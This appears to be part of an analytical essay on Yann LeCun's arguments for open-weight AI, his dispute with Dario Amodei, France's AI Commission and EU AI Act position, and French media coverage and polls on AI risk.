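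LeCun also doesn't distinguish between publishing research and releasing a powerful model when he compares AI to the printing press. At VivaTech he said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, and that anyone who blocks AI as too dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". He thinks LLMs, like printing, spread knowledge but don't generate it, though by October, in Seoul, he was making an exception for mathematics and software.

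The comparison works much better for scientific papers than for model weights. Someone who reads a paper on how to train a model still needs data, skilled people and a great deal of computing power to build one, while someone who downloads the weights has the finished model. A government could leave publication unrestricted and still require tests before the release of the most capable systems, so LeCun's strong case for open research doesn't settle what to do about open weights.

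### Who gains from openness

Meta, LeCun's employer, stood to gain from his arguments. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Meta might want its open Llama models to become for AI what Android is for smartphones, a common base on which it could sell other services. But it also thought LeCun might have started the open-release policy himself. At VivaTech, he said Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, argued vehemently for it before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Talk of restricting publications was one of his reasons for leaving in 2025. This makes it unlikely that he was only repeating the company's position.

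His financial interest now lies with AMI Labs, which competes with the LLM companies and has raised almost €900 million, according to Monde Numérique's *900 millions pour changer l’IA*.

His rivals have interests too, since companies that sell access to closed models benefit when governments look harder at open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out. Some critics see the fear itself as a sales technique. In *What is ‘AI Anxiety’?* (2023), the sociologist Antonio Casilli recounts telling the newspaper Libération that AI's producers spread alarming stories to make their technology seem almost magical. LeCun disagrees that such stories help sell AI. He told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

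The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit Hinton, Bengio and Russell, because they weren't running companies that sell closed models. LeCun said instead that their warnings gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct.

Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. But the best argument on each side doesn't depend on the honesty of the person making it, even if that person worked for Meta or sells a closed model. Supporters of open research argue that a few companies could gain enormous influence over what people read, and opponents argue that nobody can recall published weights. Motive matters more when a company forecasts how dangerous its next system will be, because outsiders often can't check the forecast.

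### The dispute with Amodei

The argument over open models became much more heated in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies opposed restrictions in a letter to Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed it later, but Anthropic didn't.

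Amodei answered his critics in the July post, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. Instead, he asked for tighter controls on chips going to China and for action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. He also wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

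LeCun had said at VivaTech a month earlier that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Amodei's post didn't change his mind. On 22 November he wrote on X that, since GPT-2, Amodei had always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, gives the English wording.

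LeCun was responding to an old video of Amodei testifying to a US Senate committee in July 2023. Amodei said that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but that it loses all control of the model in an uncontrolled open release. In the passage quoted in 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei warns about uncontrolled release but does not ask for a ban.

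The reference to GPT-2 is better founded. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research director, held back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Researchers at Cornell later tested how credible its writing was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size that OpenAI had already released. Holding back the larger one therefore probably achieved little. That is a fair reason to be sceptical of later warnings, but it can't show that a far more capable model is safe to release seven years later.

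LeCun also gives two incompatible accounts of Amodei. In October he called him "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. In November he described the same warnings as a way to keep control. The Decoder reported that in an earlier attack on Threads, he presented dishonesty and delusion as alternatives. He hasn't shown which is true, but the case for open models doesn't depend on the answer.

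A better criticism is that Amodei's proposals could amount to a ban without being called one. Mike Masnick says in the title of a July article that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes open models good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

The effect of compulsory tests on open models depends largely on what the tests would require. If developers had to show only that a model gives no serious help with making a biological weapon, even after someone has modified it, some open models could pass. If developers also had to show that they could monitor every user or withdraw the model later, no open model could pass. LeCun would then be right about the effect, whatever Amodei intended. Amodei didn't specify the tests in his post, but he wrote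 that testing should establish whether open models are riskier and that nobody should decide this in advance.

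## How France responded, and what the interviews counted for there

A French government committee that included LeCun considered the risks of open models well before his quarrel with Amodei. On 19 September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, gave fifteen people six months to propose changes to France's AI strategy. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023) lists LeCun among them as Meta's chief AI scientist. The other members included Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French AI company Mistral; a scientific director at Google; a trade union officer; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who was by then a consultant.

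The committee, soon renamed the AI Commission, gave LeCun a much more direct route to the government than an interview on France Inter, because it met weekly to write recommendations that the government had asked for.

### What the AI Commission concluded

In *AI: Our Ambition for France*, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission (2024) asked "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered no, but called for vigilance. It wrote that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity. It added that no system could yet surpass people at every task, let alone threaten their existence, and that such systems might never exist. It still wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. It also proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

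The reassurance is limited because it concerns the systems of early 2024, and people who feared extinction were mostly worried about later ones. The Commission discussed those in another chapter, where it predicted that machines would gradually overtake people in more and more areas, at an uncertain date. It warned there of a weakened democracy, workers with no place, and power in a few hands, but it didn't discuss whether people could keep control of the machines.

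The Commission also confused the two 2023 documents. It described a declaration comparing the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, which is the Statement on AI Risk, but its footnote cites the pause letter. The mistake matters a little because it hides the position of people like Altman and Amodei, who accepted the warning without asking for a pause.

Some of the Commission's reasoning resembles LeCun's. It cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often the hardest for machines, and used the self-driving car as its example, as LeCun had on franceinfo. But it expected AI models to gradually learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, helped by more data, cheaper computing and probably a mixture of machine learning and hand-written rules. This forecast was more hopeful about the existing line of research than the one LeCun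 gave TIME the same winter.

The Commission came much closer to LeCun's view on openness. It judged that open foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. It recommended public support for open models because outsiders could inspect them, new companies could enter the market, and fewer developers would have to spend energy training a model from scratch. But it treated openness as a matter of degree, and described the models of Meta and Mistral, which employed two of its members, as only partly open.

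It judged the risk of an open model by what the model would let someone do that they couldn't do already. Citing a study by the American research organisation RAND, it wrote that a model didn't seem to make producing a biological weapon any easier than a search engine did. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70%, but concluded that restricting new ones wouldn't reduce the risk because models already in wide circulation could do the same.

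That is a good argument for allowing the release of another model about as capable as those already available. It barely applies to the first release of a much more capable one, which is what worries Amodei. The evidence about biology also came from the models of the time. The Commission should have limited its conclusion to those models.

We can't tell how much of this came from LeCun. The members gave the report their "general approval", and the Commission described its recommendations as a majority consensus, so he may have disagreed with any given part of it. The members also held some 600 hearings with experts and interested parties. Mensch had at least as much reason as LeCun to argue for open models, and a member with no stake in either company could have found the case for competition persuasive.

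### France and the EU's rules for foundation models

While the Commission was meeting, France was trying to weaken part of the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to impose legal obligations on developers of foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters story published by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

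Developers would publish technical sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would write guidelines, and companies would have some leeway over sanctions. In a passage quoted by TechInformed, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. President Emmanuel Macron had just told a start-up event in a video message that the law should regulate uses "rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

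The three governments' proposal resembles LeCun's position, but in April 2023 he had drawn the line between research, which he thought governments should leave alone, and products, which they could regulate. Suppose Mistral sells a bank access to a language model, and the bank uses it to screen loan applications. Under the proposal, binding law would cover the screening and a code of conduct would cover the model. Under LeCun's distinction, the model is also a product once Mistral sells it, so a government could regulate it directly.

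Macron's reasons were different too. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) reports a speech he gave in Toulouse in December, after negotiators had agreed on the Act. He complained that Europe was far behind the Chinese and the Americans and might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". Someone could share this worry whether they thought the risk of extinction was large or zero. Critics of the joint paper blamed pressure from Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, which is a simpler explanation than LeCun's radio interviews. LeCun's seat on the Commission shows that he could speak to people in government that autumn, but not that he changed their position on the Act.

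France didn't get its way on the main point, since the final Act contains binding obligations for general-purpose models. It later supported delaying the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years, according to *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a CeSIA newsletter article from spring 2026. Those obligations cover uses such as recruitment and credit, which are what Macron had said the law should regulate.

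### Scientists, critics and campaigners

Many of the French scientists and writers whose work bears on LeCun's case were not replying to him. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université, published *Le Mythe de la singularité* (The Myth of the Singularity) in 2017, six years before the pause letter. He found no good scientific grounds for expecting the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people and progress escapes human control. His argument supports LeCun's against predictions of doom, but he is more sceptical about the technology than LeCun, who has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

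Michael I. Jordan, an American machine learning expert who now works at Inria in Paris, objects to the goal of human-level AI. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he argued that imitating human intelligence distracts engineers from building reliable systems out of data, computers and people. In his example, a doctor treated white spots on a prenatal scan as a sign of Down's syndrome, using statistics from an older machine with a lower resolution. Jordan suspected that the spots were just noise on the newer machine. Neither the danger of that mistake nor the way to fix it depended on progress towards superintelligence. Jordan's argument gives LeCun some support against talk of an imminent takeover, but it also counts against LeCun's own aim of building human-level AI.

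Laurence Devillers and Anne Alombert are more concerned with what AI does to people now. Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université, studies machines that detect and imitate emotion, and warns that they can influence people without their noticing. Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8, worries that people who let machines write for them will lose some of their ability to write and think.

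Both women could be right about these harms even if LeCun is right about extinction. Alombert's concern is harder for him to answer, because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He proposes a wide choice of assistants, which would help if the problem is a few companies deciding what everyone reads. But people can become just as dependent on an assistant they chose from many.

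Others in France take the loss of control seriously. Opponents of the AI Commission answered its report with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* (AI: Our Fears for France), whose title parodies the original. The counter-report challenged a collective document that LeCun had approved only in general terms, so it responds to him less directly than Harari or Russell did.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, treats loss of control over AI as a serious risk, alongside scams and deepfakes. In its 2026 poll, it asked the public about international red lines, compulsory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and compulsory incident reporting. LeCun's charge of obscurantism hardly applies to the last three, since laboratories could still publish research under them. It applies more to red lines if they prohibit capabilities as well as uses, because banning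 a capability could restrict research.

French industry has its own reasons to doubt warnings about AI. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has criticised the use of fear as marketing, and Casilli has a similar suspicion. LeCun agrees with Mensch about open models but not about fear being used as marketing. Mistral, which releases some of its models openly and competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, also stands to gain if governments dismiss its rivals' warnings.

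Members of parliament were milder. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, who wrote a parliamentary report on AI in late 2024, attributed both excessive hopes and "des craintes pas toujours justifiées" (fears that aren't always justified) to AI's long presence in science fiction. LeCun also thinks the fear comes from people themselves, though he blames human nature more than films. According to the Assemblée nationale record, the opening speaker at a hearing in the 2025–26 session mentioned jobs, the environment and copyright, which are much less drastic concerns than extinction.

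### Whom the stations invited

France Inter's plans for 10 February 2025, the first day of an international AI summit in Paris, show that its coverage depended little on LeCun. Radio France announced Mensch and Xavier Niel, the founder of the telecommunications group Iliad, for the long interview at 8.20. The head of the defence company Thales had the 7.50 slot. Amodei was to give a long interview in the evening programme, broadcast live from the summit. Other programmes covered medicine, AI-generated music, robots in Chinese care homes, the environment and low-paid AI workers in Kenya. Listeners could then phone in about their future with AI.

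On one of the most obvious days to invite LeCun, the station scheduled a long interview with one of the people he accuses of exaggerating the danger. LeCun may have been unavailable or declined, and a schedule published four days earlier doesn't prove who finally spoke. But the plans suggest that French public radio wasn't a platform for his side alone, and that the producers didn't see extinction as the main question about AI.

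France Culture's programme that month on "strong AI", meaning AI that could do everything a person can, was much closer to LeCun's subject. Ganascia, the engineer and writer Axel Cypel, and Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, were to discuss whether such AI was scientifically plausible and whether the worries about it were justified. According to Sorbonne Université, the programme also included a Paris laboratory's attempt to control a robot by combining a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. The producers reasoned that a machine able to do everything a human does should be able to open a door or pick up a glass. Listeners who had not heard LeCun could therefore still encounter an argument much like the one he makes about household tasks.

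Searching every edition of Radio France's monthly guest tables would give firmer evidence about later years, including how often LeCun appeared and whether Amodei or Mensch appeared more. The April edition, *Baromètre du pluralisme* (2026), lists 1,849 different guests on three stations. LeCun isn't among France Inter's guests for the first six days of that month, but that is far too short a period to mean much.

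The lists don't record what a guest said, how long they spoke or whether the presenter challenged them. They cover only programmes that Radio France counts as contributing to news, and they leave out declined invitations. The subject labels are very broad. In the France Inter table, a philosophy programme with a professional cyclist is labelled "science and technology" and "sport". Radio France notes that AI generated this table and a person checked it. A researcher looking for discussions of AI risk would have to search by guest name and then listen to the recordings.

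A complete list of LeCun's interviews wouldn't show whether they influenced policy, because he also advised the government directly for six months, while Mistral was arguing for some of the same things. Evidence of the radio interviews' influence would be something like a minister's note or a speech that took up an argument he had made on air.

### "IApocalypse", September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some of the loudest warnings about AI were coming from inside the companies that build it. *C'est une IApocalypse !* (Becker, 2026), a Radio France newsletter about the future of radio, reported on 18 September that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Donald Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk wanted to slow the AI race, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the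 chipmaker Nvidia didn't.

Amodei and Altman now supported slowing down, so a French reader could no longer attribute the idea to outsiders who didn't understand the technology. LeCun had an answer to this, since he already accused Amodei of exaggerating to keep control. But Becker doesn't mention him in the newsletter, where the people who speak against a slowdown are two company heads with a lot to lose from one.

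Becker's tone is joking. Becker follows Hubinger's figure with "Oups !" and later discusses the price of Meta's new paid features. After reporting that OpenAI won't go public for now, Becker looks ahead to next year, "if the AIs haven't killed us by then". The newsletter is for people interested in radio and reaches a far smaller and more specialised audience than the morning show, so it is weak evidence of what most listeners heard that month. But it does show that a writer at Radio France could treat extinction as a topic familiar enough to joke about rather than explain.

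### What French people told pollsters

Polls suggest that the French public was more cautious than LeCun. The AI Commission cited an online survey that Ipsos carried out for the insurer AXA in May and June 2023, in which 68% of French respondents thought AI development should be paused. The figure was 74% in the United States and 79% in China. Ipsos surveyed 19,000 members of the public in 15 countries, or about 1,270 per country if the samples were equal.

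The Commission introduced this result as if it came from a year after ChatGPT's launch. That date fits a different survey it cited, which Ipsos conducted for the consultancy Sopra Steria among 1,000 adults in October and November 2023. In that survey, 77% called AI a real revolution and 55% said they were familiar with ChatGPT. The AXA survey took place much closer to the pause letter and the Statement, when the idea of a pause was in the news. The question, as the Commission worded it, also didn't specify how long the pause would last or which systems it would cover, so the 68% weren't necessarily supporting the letter's six-month pause.

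The polling company OpinionWay asked about similar issues for CeSIA three years later. Only 8% wanted to speed up the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. CeSIA says accelerated development unites everyone against it. This is an exaggeration, because half of the respondents chose neither speeding up nor sharply slowing down or pausing. The two polls used different questions and answer choices, so the drop from 68% to 42% doesn't show that support for a pause fell.

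In the same poll, 75% feared losing control of certain AI systems, which could mean anything from a company's software agent deleting files to human extinction. The poll also found that 78% worried that AI might help someone design chemical or biological weapons, a more specific concern and one more relevant to LeCun's defence of open weights. CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules and doesn't give the sample size in its article, so these figures deserve more caution than the Ipsos ones.

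The AXA survey suggests that, within weeks of LeCun's public attack on the pause letter, most French people disagreed with him about the general idea of a pause. A poll of this kind can't show whether he reassured anyone. That would require comparing people who had heard him with similar people who hadn't, ideally before and after a broadcast.
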